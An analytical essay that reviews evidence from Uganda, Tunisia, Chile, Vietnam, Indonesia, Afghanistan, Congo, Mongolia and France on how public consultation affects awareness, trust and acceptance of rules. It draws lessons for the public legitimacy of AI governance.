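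## How the wider public hears of a process, and whom it believes

A convener can answer every recommendation on time and still gain nothing if most people never hear about it. The Irish, Belgian and Korean experiments avoided this problem because the researchers described the process to every respondent. Outside an experiment, people have to come across the news themselves, often in a sentence or two from someone who already has an opinion about the process.

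### How many people hear about it

About two thirds of voters in Ireland had heard of the assembly on abortion, which is probably near the top of the range. That assembly dealt with one of the country's most bitterly disputed questions, and a national referendum followed. An assembly on AI rules is unlikely to get that much attention. Meta's published results from its forums and OpenAI's from its survey don't include a figure for public awareness.

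Jelle Turkenburg spent four years studying how local participation in the Netherlands affects people who mostly don't take part. Three of his cases were participatory budgets in Amsterdam and Enschede, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, and the fourth was a citizens' assembly in the province of Drenthe. According to the University of Twente, which awarded him a doctorate for the work in May 2026, about three quarters of the people he surveyed were broadly aware of the process in their area, but they often knew only about the vote. Most saw little of the discussion before it, and even less of what the authorities did afterwards.

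Most people who knew about these processes already followed politics or trusted politicians. In most of the cases, greater awareness did not lead to greater political trust. People who understood how a process worked and what came of it judged it more favourably, but they did not extend that approval to politics in general.

This is a problem for a convener who hopes to win over distrustful people. In the earlier invented example, participation raised acceptance four times as much for a distrustful person (0.96 points) as for a trusting one (0.24 points), provided that both heard about it. But if only 20% of distrustful people hear about it, compared with 80% of trusting people, the average gain is 0.19 points in both groups.

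Some of the people Turkenburg interviewed had heard about a process and thought it trivial. They called it "pseudocracy", meaning a say on minor matters while politicians decide the important ones elsewhere. One complained of having a say over "a patch of grass", and another wanted later rounds to involve more money and bigger issues. An AI company should expect the same complaint if it asks the public how chatty its model should be but decides alone how powerful a model to release.

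*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Turkenburg, 2025) used 23 interviews in Amsterdam to examine how people reach such judgements. Interviewees interpreted the same budget differently, and their existing views of government limited how much good the budget could do. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that raising awareness won't affect everyone in the same way, even if every household receives the same leaflet.

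### Using a panel's work without trusting it

Many Americans are unsure whether to trust a mini-public after learning what one is. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, surveyed 1,561 people in the Portland area of Oregon, Massachusetts and California shortly before the November 2018 elections. They described mini-publics and asked how much people would trust one with each of eight jobs. The average score was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 33% and 42% were unsure on each question. Only 25% would trust a mini-public to make decisions for the wider public, while 39% would not.

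People of colour trusted mini-publics slightly more than white people did, though Már and Gastil had expected them to be especially wary because richer and more confident people can dominate a discussion. Poorer people and younger people were also a little more trusting than richer and older ones. Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats, and this was the largest gap, though still modest.

Brennan and Suiter, in *What Determines the Maxi-Public's Perceived Legitimacy of Citizens Assemblies?*, suggest that outsiders might hesitate to trust assemblies because the assemblies are new, may not represent everyone, and lack formal authority. Conveners usually respond by explaining how carefully they designed the process. Már and Gastil tested this response on 554 of the Californians by varying whether they read that a panel was randomly selected, met for four days, heard from independent experts,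 and heard from both advocates and opponents. None of these details raised trust, and reading that the panel had heard from both sides lowered it by 0.04, perhaps because it made the panel sound like ordinary politics.

The panels in question were Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which about 20 people study a measure on the ballot and write a one-page statement for voters. In Oregon, the state prints the statement in the official pamphlet that it sends to voters, which solves much of the awareness problem. Már and Gastil randomly varied which documents people saw:

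- In the Portland area, 54% of those who saw only the ordinary pamphlet supported a housing bond and 27% opposed it. Among those who also saw the panel's statement, 36% supported it and 49% opposed it.
- In California, people who saw the ordinary pamphlet opposed a rent control measure by 40% to 28%. Those who saw the statement instead were almost evenly split, though this difference just missed statistical significance.
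- In Massachusetts, the statement did not change how people planned to vote on hospital staffing, but it did make their factual beliefs more accurate.

The Portland result comes from about 70 people per group, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, Már and Gastil found no sign that any of these effects depended on how much people trusted mini-publics, which suggests that people who doubt a panel can still find its page of arguments useful.

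This gives a convener a more modest goal than trust. A company with a popular chatbot could show a panel's one-page statement to every user, as Oregon shows one to voters. But people who avoid the chatbot would not see it, and some users would suspect the company of editing it. Also, the American experiments measured how people planned to vote, not whether the losers accepted the result.

### Uganda's eight-year consultation

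Most conveners can't print their findings in a state pamphlet, so people hear what happened from someone else. The best study of how this works comes from Uganda, where the government involved the public in writing a constitution on a scale no AI consultation has approached.

Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Movement took power in Uganda in 1986 and set up a constitutional commission two years later. By 1992 the commission had held 86 district seminars, visited all 813 sub-counties to explain what a constitution was, and returned to each to collect views. It received 25,547 written submissions. It had rejected a proposal to survey a representative sample because its members thought people would become attached to a constitution by debating it. Voters then elected most of a Constituent Assembly, which debated the draft for 16 months and adopted the final text in 1995.

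Political scientist Devra Moehler surveyed 820 randomly sampled Ugandans in early 2001 to find out whether the plan had worked. *Distrusting Democrats* (Moehler, 2008) gives the full account, and *Public Participation and Support for the Constitution in Uganda* describes the survey in detail. She asked people whether they had done any of six things: attended a seminar with the commission, helped to write a submission, gone to a meeting about the constitution, gone to a campaign rally for the assembly, voted for a delegate, or followed the assembly's debates. On average, people had done one and a half of these. About a third had done none, and only 13% had done three or more. People took part mainly because local leaders drew them in, and less because of their own education, wealth or interest in politics.

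She measured support for the constitution with four questions, much like the ones Hirschl and Hudson later used.

| Question | Supportive answers | Higher among people who took part more? |
|---|---|---|
| Are your views in the constitution? | 35% (all or most) | Yes |
| Does it express Ugandans' values and aspirations? | 80% | No |
| Should people abide by it even if they disagree with it? | 74% | Yes |
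| Should Uganda keep it instead of designing another? | 78% | No |

Support was high. On the question about values, Uganda ranked above all seven other African countries with comparable surveys, including much richer and more stable ones such as Botswana. Anyone who looked only at the national figures would have concluded that participation had worked.

Comparing individuals gives a different result. Moehler combined the answers to the four questions into a score from 0 to 4 and adjusted for factors such as age, wealth and support for the government. Someone who had done all six activities scored only 0.30 points higher than someone who had done none, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual level. That estimate excludes three very active people who gave the constitution the lowest possible score, and including them lowers it to about 0.18.

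I think Moehler is slightly too quick to discount the two positive results in the table. She argues, correctly, that people may obey a constitution out of habit or fear, but her question was whether people *should* abide by it, which is close to the definition of perceived legitimacy. Participation may have raised perceived legitimacy a little, though not nearly enough to explain why support was so high across the country.

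### Why Ugandans believed their local leaders

Where people lived affected their support more than whether they had taken part. In four of the 11 districts that Moehler visited, support was 0.31 to 0.47 points lower than elsewhere, even after the adjustments. Differences in ethnicity, religion, wealth and education did not explain the gap.

Her interviews suggest a reason: almost nobody could get hold of the documents in which the commission had carefully recorded what people proposed and how it used their proposals. Only 19% of the people surveyed had ever seen the constitution, and 11% had read any of it. Of 81 people she interviewed at length, two had read any of the commission's draft or reports. One man in Iganga district compared his contribution to a parcel given to a messenger who never returned. He thought his views were in the constitution, "but I never heard back."

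People therefore asked those who seemed to know, above all the delegates they had elected to the assembly. In most places the delegates supported the government and told people that the process had been fair. But Paul Ssemogerere, a delegate in Mpigi district who ran against Museveni for president in 1996, denounced the whole process. A man there who had taken part in the meetings and voted told Moehler that the assembly election had gone well in his own area, but that the government had pushed its candidates through elsewhere. He had not seen this himself and said of his delegate, "That is what he told us when he came back."

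So two people could take part in the same way and reach opposite conclusions because they heard different accounts of what happened next. Moehler concludes that support was high because most local leaders sided with the government, and that a participatory process could even reduce support where the opposition is stronger.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Leaders may have echoed their voters' opinions as well as shaping them, and opposition politicians tend to win seats in places that already dislike the government. Moehler also picked out the four districts from her interviews before analysing the survey, so the survey confirms that opinion was worse there but doesn't show that the leaders caused this. Finally, comparing people who took part with people who didn't would miss any benefit that both groups shared, such as reassurance from knowing that the commission had toured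 the country. That knowledge wasn't enough on its own in the hostile districts, but it might have helped in the others.

Hardly anyone reads an AI company's rules, just as hardly anyone reads Uganda's constitution. Most people will learn about a consultation on the company's rules from journalists, politicians, trade unions or critics of the industry. If the people a distrustful group listens to say the company ignored its panel, a well-documented website probably won't change many minds.

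### More democratic and less trusting

In her chapter of *Accountability Through Public Opinion* (2011), edited by Odugbemi and Lee, Moehler reports that taking part made people more committed to democracy and more knowledgeable about politics, but less trusting of institutions such as the courts. She calls these people "distrusting democrats".

Moehler argues that the process taught Ugandans how a democratic government ought to behave, and they then noticed that theirs did not. One man who had signed his village's submission complained that Museveni had ruled for 15 years and was still in power. People who knew a lot about politics but cared little about democracy were no less trusting than others. The fall in trust is significant only at the 10% level, and Moehler estimated it from a single survey taken years afterwards, so its exact size is unreliable.

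She does not regard the loss of trust as a failure, because a new constitution needs citizens who will notice when leaders break it, even if this causes disillusionment in the short term. Later events gave some support to the Ugandans' suspicions. Tripp writes in *The Politics of Constitution Making in Uganda* that the country has "slid backward precipitously" on civil and political rights since 1995. In 2005, despite strong general support for the constitution, parliament removed one of its most important rules, the limit of two presidential terms, and Museveni ran again the next year.

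Muhammad and Nakasujja report in *A deaf democracy* that Ugandans still strongly favour democracy, but fewer than half trust their members of parliament and local councillors. It would be far-fetched to attribute this to a consultation from the early 1990s, given how much Museveni's long rule has done to cause it.

A convener who judges success only by trust could therefore wrongly conclude that the process failed. If people spend three weekends learning how a government uses AI and come away trusting that government less, they may have gained a more accurate picture of it.

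### Tunisia and the problem of self-selection

Tunisia's experience looks much more favourable to participation. After the revolution of 2011, an elected assembly wrote a constitution while holding public meetings and inviting proposals. Maboudi and Nadi (2022), in *From Public Participation to Constitutional Legitimacy*, used a survey of 1,220 Tunisians from 2014, soon after the assembly adopted the constitution. Of those surveyed, 53% supported it. People who had taken part were more likely than others to support the constitution and to know what was in it, especially if they had tried to influence it. Maboudi and Nadi think that participation taught people about the constitution and that knowing more made them like it more.

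Their definition of taking part includes voting for the assembly and even following the news, as Hirschl and Hudson point out. Only 6% of respondents had attended a meeting about the constitution, and 5% (about 60 people) had worked to influence it.

The more serious problem is self-selection, because people who already liked the new order had more reason to take part. Suppose that half of a country welcomes a revolution and half does not, and that taking part has no effect on anyone:

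| | Take part | Support the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| People who welcome the revolution | 60% | 80% |
| People who don't | 20% | 20% |

Three quarters of the participants will be people who welcomed the revolution, so 65% of participants will support the constitution, compared with 40% of everyone else. A researcher who surveyed both groups could easily mistake this 25-point gap for the effect of participation. Statistical controls help only if the survey measured whatever made people take part. Participants' greater knowledge doesn't prove that participation had an effect either, because enthusiasts also learn more.

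Self-selection should have made participation look more effective in Uganda too, but Moehler found almost no effect. One difference is that local leaders in Uganda recruited people on both sides, and another is what the leaders said afterwards. In Tunisia, opposition parties and trade unions used protests and public campaigns to make Ennahda, the moderate Islamist party that led the assembly, change several disputed provisions. Most groups accepted the final text, so participants would have heard good things about it from many sources. The public could also point to results. In *Reconstituting Tunisia*, Maboudi found that 43% of more than 2,500 proposals from citizens matched provisions in the final draft, though some of those provisions would no doubt have been included anyway.

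This broad support didn't last. JURIST's *Tunisia dispatch* (2022) describes a peaceful transfer of power in 2019 but also public services that stayed slow and inadequate. President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution a year later, through a referendum in which less than a third of voters took part. A contributor to TIMEP, a Washington institute that studies the Middle East, argued that Saied was using citizen engagement to justify one-man rule. Maboudi and Nadi's survey measured public opinion just after a hard-won agreement, and that opinion turned out to be a poor guide to whether people would defend the agreement seven years later.

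### Chile's rejected draft

Chile had one of the most open constitutional processes of recent years. In October 2020, a year after mass protests, 78% of voters voted for a new constitution. They then elected a convention of 155 people, with equal numbers of men and women, seats for indigenous peoples and many members from outside the established parties. Nearly a million people signed proposals submitted by the public, and the convention had to debate any proposal with at least 15,000 signatures. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the convention's draft.

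A simple explanation is that people disliked the text. It would have abolished the Senate, declared Chile a plurinational state and recognised indigenous justice systems, all of which were divisive. This explanation fits the experiments in which people cared more about the outcome than the procedure.

The electorate had also changed. Voting was voluntary in 2020, when about half of those eligible took part, but compulsory in 2022, when turnout reached about 86%. Votes for change fell from 5.9 million to 4.9 million between the two referendums, while votes against rose by more than six million. Many of those extra voters had stayed away from the earlier stages, and the process had done little to win them over.

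Other Chileans blame the draft's defeat on the people who spoke for and against it. Opponents campaigned hard, and false claims circulated, including that the state would take people's homes. The convention also damaged its own reputation, most memorably when a member who had campaigned as a cancer patient admitted that he didn't have cancer. President Gabriel Boric, who was unpopular at the time, supported the draft, and its share of the vote was close to his approval rating.

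The second vote helps a little in choosing between these explanations. A second body, with a right-wing majority, wrote a much more conservative draft, and about 56% of voters rejected it in December 2023. Neither the first draft's left-wing content nor loyalty to Boric, who wasn't behind the conservative text, can explain that defeat. General distrust of politicians could explain both results, but so could the content of the drafts, since each pleased one side and alarmed the other, leaving moderate voters with good reasons to reject both.

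I find the last explanation the most convincing, partly because it fits Uganda and Tunisia. The right held less than a third of the seats in Chile's first convention, too few to block anything, so its politicians had little to lose by campaigning against the draft. Chile's drafters, unlike Tunisia's, could finish without satisfying their strongest opponents, who then explained the draft to millions of people who had taken no part in writing it.

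## Field evidence from countries with weak or distrusted institutions

Uganda, Tunisia and Chile each consulted the whole nation, which left researchers with no unconsulted group for comparison. In Vietnam, Indonesia, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers chose at random which firms or villages would have more of a say in real decisions. In Vietnam, they also sent auditors to check whether firms followed the rule.

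### Vietnam's chemical safety rules

In 2014 Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, used the draft to test whether inviting firms to comment on a regulation makes them more likely to comply with it. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association partly funded by the government and led by Communist Party members.

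The firms had reason to be suspicious of the government. In a 2016 survey, 61% of private Vietnamese companies said the state favoured large, elite firms. Nearly half of the firms in the experiment thought officials might use regulations to extract bribes. Since 2008 the law had required ministries to publish draft regulations for at least 60 days of comment, but many published them late or not at all.

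The chamber's representatives visited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi, in three randomly assigned groups:

- The control group (388 firms) watched a video about the chamber's general efforts to pass on the views of business.
- The information group (295 firms) received the draft regulation and watched a video explaining 11 of its clauses.
- The comment group (517 firms) received the same information and then answered questions about each clause's cost, quality and need for improvement.

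Comparing the second and third groups separates the effect of having a say from the effect of learning about the rule. About 13 months later, chemical safety auditors who didn't know the purpose of the experiment went back to the 830 firms still taking part. They offered free advice and asked to see the factory floor.

| Outcome | Control | Information | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the auditor in | about 60% | about 58% | about 66% |
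| Average share of relevant clauses met | 36% | 35% | 40% |

The first row is a rough calculation from the published estimates. Malesky and Taussig estimate that being asked to comment raised access by 9.3 percentage points and compliance by 5.5, after adjusting for firms' size, industry and location. They give the comment group's compliance as 42% in their introduction, apparently because they added the 5.5 points to the control group's figure instead of the information group's, which was slightly lower.

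The compliance result depends heavily on the score of zero given to every firm that kept the auditor out. Dividing the second row by the first gives the average score of the firms that auditors inspected, which is about 60% in all three groups. The whole difference in the table therefore comes from how many firms let auditors in. If the firms that refused were just as safe as the rest, asking for comments had no effect on safety.

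Malesky and Taussig checked whether firms that refused inspection could account for the effect. It remains statistically significant as long as those firms met no more than about 32% of the clauses, roughly half as many as the inspected firms. That is plausible, since a firm that complies less has more reason to refuse. In districts where almost every firm let the auditors in, the gain was also about six points, but those districts had only 207 firms and the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

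The evidence for the effect on access is stronger. A suspicious firm takes a risk when it lets in an inspector with government connections, so granting access is better evidence of acceptance than a survey answer. The main reservation is that Malesky and Taussig did not list access as an outcome in their preregistered plan.

They also asked whether officials understood businesses like the respondent's well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 50% to 73% in the comment group and from 52% to 69% among the other firms. The gain was about seven points larger in the comment group, though more than a third of that difference came from its lower starting point. The chamber's visits and offer of free advice may explain the large rise among firms not asked to comment. But every firm received those, leaving none for comparison, so a national trend could also explain the rise.

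### Why being asked mattered to Vietnamese firms

Only 28% of the firms in the comment group made a comment specific enough for the ministry to use, and firms' comments led directly to just three changes. But when Malesky and Taussig excluded the firms that had made usable comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the effects were no smaller. Winning concessions doesn't seem to be why the firms cooperated, which fits Lind and Tyler's emphasis on respect.

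In Vietnam, 97 firms from the information group also received a report on how the government had responded to other firms' comments. The report had no detectable effect on whether they let auditors in or complied. In Hirschl and Hudson's constitution experiment, by contrast, a good account of the process had a larger effect than commenting.

One likely reason for the contrast is the effort the Vietnamese organisers made. The chamber sent someone to each firm, insisted on seeing the chief executive and succeeded 64% of the time. Such a visit must have been unusual for the owner of a small firm that officials normally ignored, and the effects were strongest among small and medium-sized firms.

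In a later online survey experiment, reported in *How do firms feel about participation by their peers* (2019), Malesky and Taussig found that learning about other firms' participation in a consultation improved firms' views of the state's authority to regulate, but not of the regulation itself. Publicising a consultation might therefore bring a government some general goodwill without making the particular rule more acceptable.

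Malesky and Taussig doubt that firms would keep believing in the process if their comments so rarely changed anything. They measured the effects of one round of comments on one regulation, so they can't tell how firms would respond to further invitations after their earlier comments had changed nothing.

### Village votes in Indonesia

The Vietnamese firms could only advise, but *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) tested what happens when people make the choice themselves. The study worked with an Indonesian government programme, financed by a World Bank loan, in which each village proposed two building projects a year, one chosen by the whole village and one by its women.

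In 32 villages, representatives chose the projects at meetings, as usual. In another 17, selected at random, every adult could vote. The meetings drew about 48 people on average, most of them officials and group representatives, while the votes drew 807, or 79% of those eligible.

Voting had no effect on what type of project the village as a whole proposed. But it made people much happier with the choice:

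| Villagers' answers | Effect of a vote |
|---|---|
| The project matches my wishes | +21 points |
| I am satisfied with the programme | +13 points |
| I would contribute labour, money or food | +17 points |

Only women could vote on the women's project, and only women became more satisfied with it. Olken also found that the gains largely remained after he accounted for each project's type and location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. These results are good evidence that the vote itself, rather than a better project, made people more satisfied.

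Despite this goodwill, approval of Indonesia's president and village heads was no higher in the villages that voted. A large gain in political trust would have been welcome, since Indonesia had been a dictatorship seven years earlier and its village heads had been widely seen as agents of the state. People seem to have judged the programme separately from the politicians.

Olken did not measure prior distrust directly, but he asked villagers beforehand whether they felt heard in the programme. The effect of voting did not clearly depend on their answers, although such a pattern would be easy to miss with only 49 villages. The effect varied more with income. A vote raised perceived fairness by about 12 points on a 100-point scale in a village near the bottom of the sample for household spending, but had no effect in one near the top.

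The last survey took place before a forum of representatives from several villages decided which projects to fund. People's satisfaction therefore did not depend on seeing a new road. In the end, 28 of the 49 villages received no money, and Olken collected no data on whether people there were still satisfied after they found out.

### Referendums and consultation in Afghanistan

*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) compared referendums with consultation as ways of choosing village projects in 250 Afghan villages. Foreign donors paid for the projects through a national programme, and grants averaged about $30,000 per village. Half of the villages chose their projects by secret ballot. In the other half, the elected village council held an open meeting to hear what people wanted and then made its own decision.

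This study is the most direct field comparison between letting villagers decide and asking for their advice, and letting them decide worked better. Referendums increased villagers' satisfaction with local governance and the local economy. The published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath et al., 2017), reports that referendums also reduced local elites' influence over the type and location of projects.

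The reduced influence of elites makes the result harder to interpret than Olken's. Afghan villagers may have been happier because they voted, or because the vote stopped a few powerful men from getting their preferred project. Either would be a good reason to hold a referendum, but only the first would show that participation makes people accept a decision they dislike.

Afghanistan also shows that a country with weak state institutions can have established local ones. The central government had little control over much of the countryside, but village councils of elders had long settled disputes and managed shared resources. People were used to reaching decisions together, even if the elders dominated and women were usually excluded. The researchers excluded the south for security reasons, so the results may not apply where the government's authority was weakest.

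### No lasting change in eastern Congo

*Institutional Change by Imitation* (2017), by Macartan Humphreys, Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra and Peter Van der Windt, describes eastern Congo as a region from which the state had "largely withdrawn". Between 2007 and 2011, an aid programme called Tuungane worked in 1,250 villages there. According to Humphreys and colleagues' *Local Accountability in Congo*, it organised elections for village committees, trained people in leadership and good governance, and had committees and residents choose and oversee development projects together.

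*Exporting democratic practices* (2019) examines whether villages kept governing themselves this way once the programme stopped requiring it. A second project gave $1,000, with no conditions attached, to each of 457 villages, only some of which had been in the programme. The researchers then observed how villagers decided what to do with the money and whether local leaders took it for themselves.

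CDEP's *Social Engineering in the Tropics* (2014), a Columbia University summary of the research, reports no evidence that two years of practice in democratic procedures affected any of several measures. The experiment is unusually convincing because it relied on what people did with real money rather than on survey answers, since people who have attended years of training tend to know which answers surveyors want.

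But the researchers were testing habits rather than acceptance, and villagers in the programme may have been as pleased with their projects as the Indonesians were with theirs. The Congolese experiment undermines the hope that a consultation will improve how leaders behave after the organisers have gone, and so give people more reason to trust those leaders next time.

### Deliberative polls in Mongolia

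Mongolia has taken deliberative polling further than almost any other country. Corruption is a common complaint there, but Mongolians trust their parliament more than South Koreans trust theirs, so Mongolia is not an extreme case of distrust.

The first poll took place in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, in December 2015. Over two days, 317 randomly selected residents discussed 14 large infrastructure projects that the city would have to borrow money to build (Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Mongolia's First Deliberative Poll*). During the event, the mayor promised to follow their priorities. He later directed the city to borrow for the projects in the order participants had ranked them, according to Stanford News (2017).

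In February 2017, Mongolia's parliament passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before it could amend certain parts of the constitution. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017) report on the first national deliberative poll, held that April, in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*. James Fishkin developed the method, and Gombojav Zandanshatar is the member of parliament who proposed the law, so neither is a neutral observer.

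The national statistics office sent interviewers to randomly selected households, and 96% of the people they selected completed the first survey. Of the 785 who then received an invitation, 669 (85%) travelled to the capital and stayed for the whole weekend. So few people refused that distrustful people can't be missing in large numbers, as they may be from citizens' assemblies elsewhere.

Participants turned against two of the most ambitious proposals. Support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61% to 30%, and support for limiting the president to a single six-year term fell from 61.5% to 41%. Of the two big parties, one most wanted a second chamber and the other an indirectly chosen president, but the draft amendment included neither. Giving up reforms they wanted was a more credible sign that politicians were listening than a promise would have been.

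Fishkin and Zandanshatar give no figures for trust in parliament before and after the event, though 89% of participants called the event valuable. Some other answers suggest that participants became more suspicious of politicians. The share who thought the same parties would control both chambers, preventing proper oversight, rose from 43% to 59%. Some Mongolians may have left better informed and less trusting, like the Ugandans who took part in writing their constitution.

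In *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, the legal scholar Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu (2017) argues that the ruling party controlled too much of the process. The party held 65 of the 76 seats in parliament after winning 45% of the vote. It appointed every member of the council in charge of the poll and chose all the themes. He also criticizes the questions as leading. In his view, people who distrusted the government were bound to agree that officials should be more accountable, and politicians then used those answers to justify a powerful new control body.

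Fishkin and Zandanshatar reply that two of the questions he quotes were not in the questionnaire and that he quotes a third without its balancing introduction. They add that the briefing book set out arguments for and against each proposal side by side. This is a fair answer about the wording, but it does not address who appointed the council or the possibility that an honest questionnaire leaves out the question people most want to ask.

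Mongolia's parliament amended the constitution in November 2019, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*. Before another national poll in 2023, critics objected that the organisers had kept the questions secret. Parliament of Mongolia's *We are awaiting what political and social questions will be answered* defends the secrecy by arguing that participants might otherwise change their minds after hearing other people's opinions. Researchers have good reasons to protect a survey from outside influence, but secrecy also stops sceptical citizens from checking whether the questions are fair.

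Direct evidence that a Mongolian poll restored anyone's trust is anecdotal. The United Nations Development Programme's *Rebuilding Trust Through Participation* (2025) describes a man in the rural district of Tumentsogt who had felt left out until he received a handwritten invitation to a local poll. "That day, I felt trust beginning to return," he said afterwards. The programme supported the poll and chose his story, which can't show how other participants felt.

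### Comparing the five countries

| Country | Who made the decision | When people saw a result | State of the institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Ministry, after comments from firms | A report within about six months | Present, but corrupt and poor at enforcing rules |
| Indonesia | Villagers chose a proposal, and a forum chose which to fund | The vote at once, and building later, if at all | Elected, but recently part of a dictatorship |
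| Afghanistan | Villagers, or a council after hearing them | Work began about a year after the council's election | Weak central government, strong village customs |
| Congo | Elected committees, with villagers | During the four-year programme | State largely absent |
| Mongolia (2017) | Parliament, after a poll | A draft within a month, and an amendment in 2019 | Working elections, but distrusted politicians |

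In the Afghan comparison, people were more satisfied when they could decide, as the Irish experiment with referendums would suggest. But the Vietnamese firms cooperated more after only giving advice, so a convener can gain cooperation without giving up the final decision.

Satisfaction does not seem to depend heavily on quick results. In Indonesia, it rose before any building had started. Visible results may matter more for keeping goodwill than for creating it, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

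The condition of the institutions is the hardest factor to assess. The gains came in places that had at least a ministry, a village council or a national programme to carry out the decision. Congo had the weakest state and the only clear null result, but the study there also measured whether habits formed over a year or more, instead of satisfaction with a choice. The five countries differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the results.

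None of the four experiments compared distrustful participants with trusting ones the way the Irish and South Korean surveys did. They show that participation can work in countries with poor institutions, but not that it works best on the people who distrust those institutions most.

### How closely AI rules resemble these cases

The chemical safety regulation has much in common with a law on AI. It was technical and vague in places, it imposed costs on businesses, and the state could not inspect every business. An AI regulator also needs access, because it can't tell whether a company's hiring software discriminates without seeing the software or its records. A government with few inspectors might well get more cooperation if it visited the affected companies before finishing the rules.

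Applying the Vietnamese result to AI has two problems. First, an explosion at a chemical store can kill the owner, who often works on the site, whereas biased hiring software mainly hurts applicants. Malesky and Taussig call for research on whether participation improves compliance when most of the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution or unsafe food. Second, they consulted the firms that had to obey the regulation, not the public. The revised Vietnamese draft let welders work 15 metres from a chemical store instead of 20. A distrustful citizen who saw an AI law change in a similar way after talks with technology companies could reasonably suspect that the companies had weakened it.

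Ordinary people are more like the Indonesian and Afghan villagers, but the decisions are very different. Villagers know whether they need a well, and most can walk to it once it is built. Few people can judge a rule about how a chatbot should handle political questions, and they may never learn whether a particular answer followed it.

A panel on AI rules also leaves out almost everyone, whereas four out of five eligible adults took part in the Indonesian votes. The women's project suggests that this difference matters, because the men, who could not vote on it, were no happier with the result.

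People in most low-trust societies also have to accept AI companies' rules written abroad. The gains in Indonesia and Afghanistan came even though outsiders supplied the money and the procedure, but villagers there used them to choose something for their own village. A Nigerian who joins an American company's online forum advises on a document that the company's staff will finish in California and apply to people worldwide.

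In all five countries, organisers also went to where people lived or worked. They visited factories, put polling stations in hamlets, held village meetings and knocked on doors. Malesky and Taussig concede that visiting every firm about every new regulation would be far too expensive, and suggest testing online consultation as a cheaper substitute. AI companies already consult people mainly online, although no one has yet shown that this works in a low-trust society.

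## What else decides acceptance where trust is low

A consultation can change what a rule says, but people are also affected by how officials or a company carry it out. Someone in Peru might think a citizens' assembly did honest work and still oppose the AI law it recommended, because she expects inspectors to take bribes.

People who distrust an authority may doubt that a rule will work, that the authority will use their money or data as promised, or that everyone else will comply. Researchers have studied these doubts most closely for carbon taxes, which charge for fossil fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release. Many economists consider these taxes the cheapest way to cut emissions, but they are among the least popular climate policies.

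### Why the French rejected a tax that would have paid most of them

France froze its carbon tax in late 2018 after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over fuel prices. The government had put most of the revenue into its general budget. A few months later, Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, asked 3,002 French people about a more generous design. It would add about 11 cents to a litre of petrol and share the revenue equally, giving each adult €110 a year. They estimated that 70% of households would gain money.

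Only 14% of respondents thought their own household would gain, 17% thought the plan would reduce pollution and fight climate change, and 10% approved of it. The doubt about its environmental effect had some basis, since the plan was expected to cut French emissions by 0.8%.

The researchers then used each person's answers about heating and driving to calculate whether their household would probably gain or lose, and told some respondents the result. They also told them that such predictions were right in five cases out of six. Anyone who accepted this, and had no reason to think their household unusual, should have put the chance that their own prediction was right at 83%. But among people who had expected to lose and were told they would probably gain, only 12% were convinced. Respondents gave more weight to bad news than to good news.

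The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), offers three possible reasons: distrust, uncertainty, and motivated reasoning (believing whatever supports the view you already hold). The survey can't fully separate them. Opponents of the tax dismissed good news more than others did, which suggests motivated reasoning, but a person who distrusts the government would probably do the same.

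But their disbelief was a cause of their opposition as well as an excuse for it. Because the researchers randomly assigned the information people received, they could estimate how beliefs changed support. In Douenne and Fabre's later summary, becoming convinced that they would personally gain made people 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, and becoming convinced that it would cut emissions added 40 points. The working paper estimates that approval could reach 90% if every mistaken belief were corrected. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the many people who ignored the evidence would respond like the few who accepted it.

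A citizens' assembly could easily have recommended this tax, but most of the people it was meant to help would still have rejected it. BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies* reports that the French climate convention proposed a large information campaign, but the 12% figure suggests that a government-run campaign would have persuaded few opponents. A one-page statement written by citizens, like those Oregon sends to voters, might do better because it wouldn't come from the government.

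### Which doubts matter most

A meta-analysis of 89 datasets, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, compared how strongly different factors correlate with support for climate taxes and laws, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Belief or attitude | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| The policy shares costs and benefits fairly | 0.73 |
| The policy will be effective | 0.54 |
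| Trust in bodies that carry out policy, such as courts and the civil service | 0.43 |
| Trust in political bodies, such as parties and the government | 0.21 |
| The policy is fair to me | 0.17 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |

The top figures are probably inflated, since people who like a policy tend to call it fair and effective. The figures for trust may also understate its importance if trust works by making people expect a policy to succeed. Fairness in the table refers to who pays and who benefits, not to how the decision was made. The low figure for "fair to me" doesn't contradict the Swedish experiments in which getting the preferred outcome mattered most, because people can want a policy that costs them money.

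Support depends more on trust in officials than on trust in politicians, which is the most useful result for a low-trust society. France, where about half the public trusts the civil service, is therefore in a better position to win support than Greece, where only a quarter does.

In *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) surveyed about 6,000 people in Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden on 16 climate policies, randomly varying the wording to imply higher or lower costs. Support fell when a policy sounded expensive, and it fell most among people with little political trust. The researchers think few people can work out what a policy will really cost, so they judge it by whether they trust the people in charge not to waste money.

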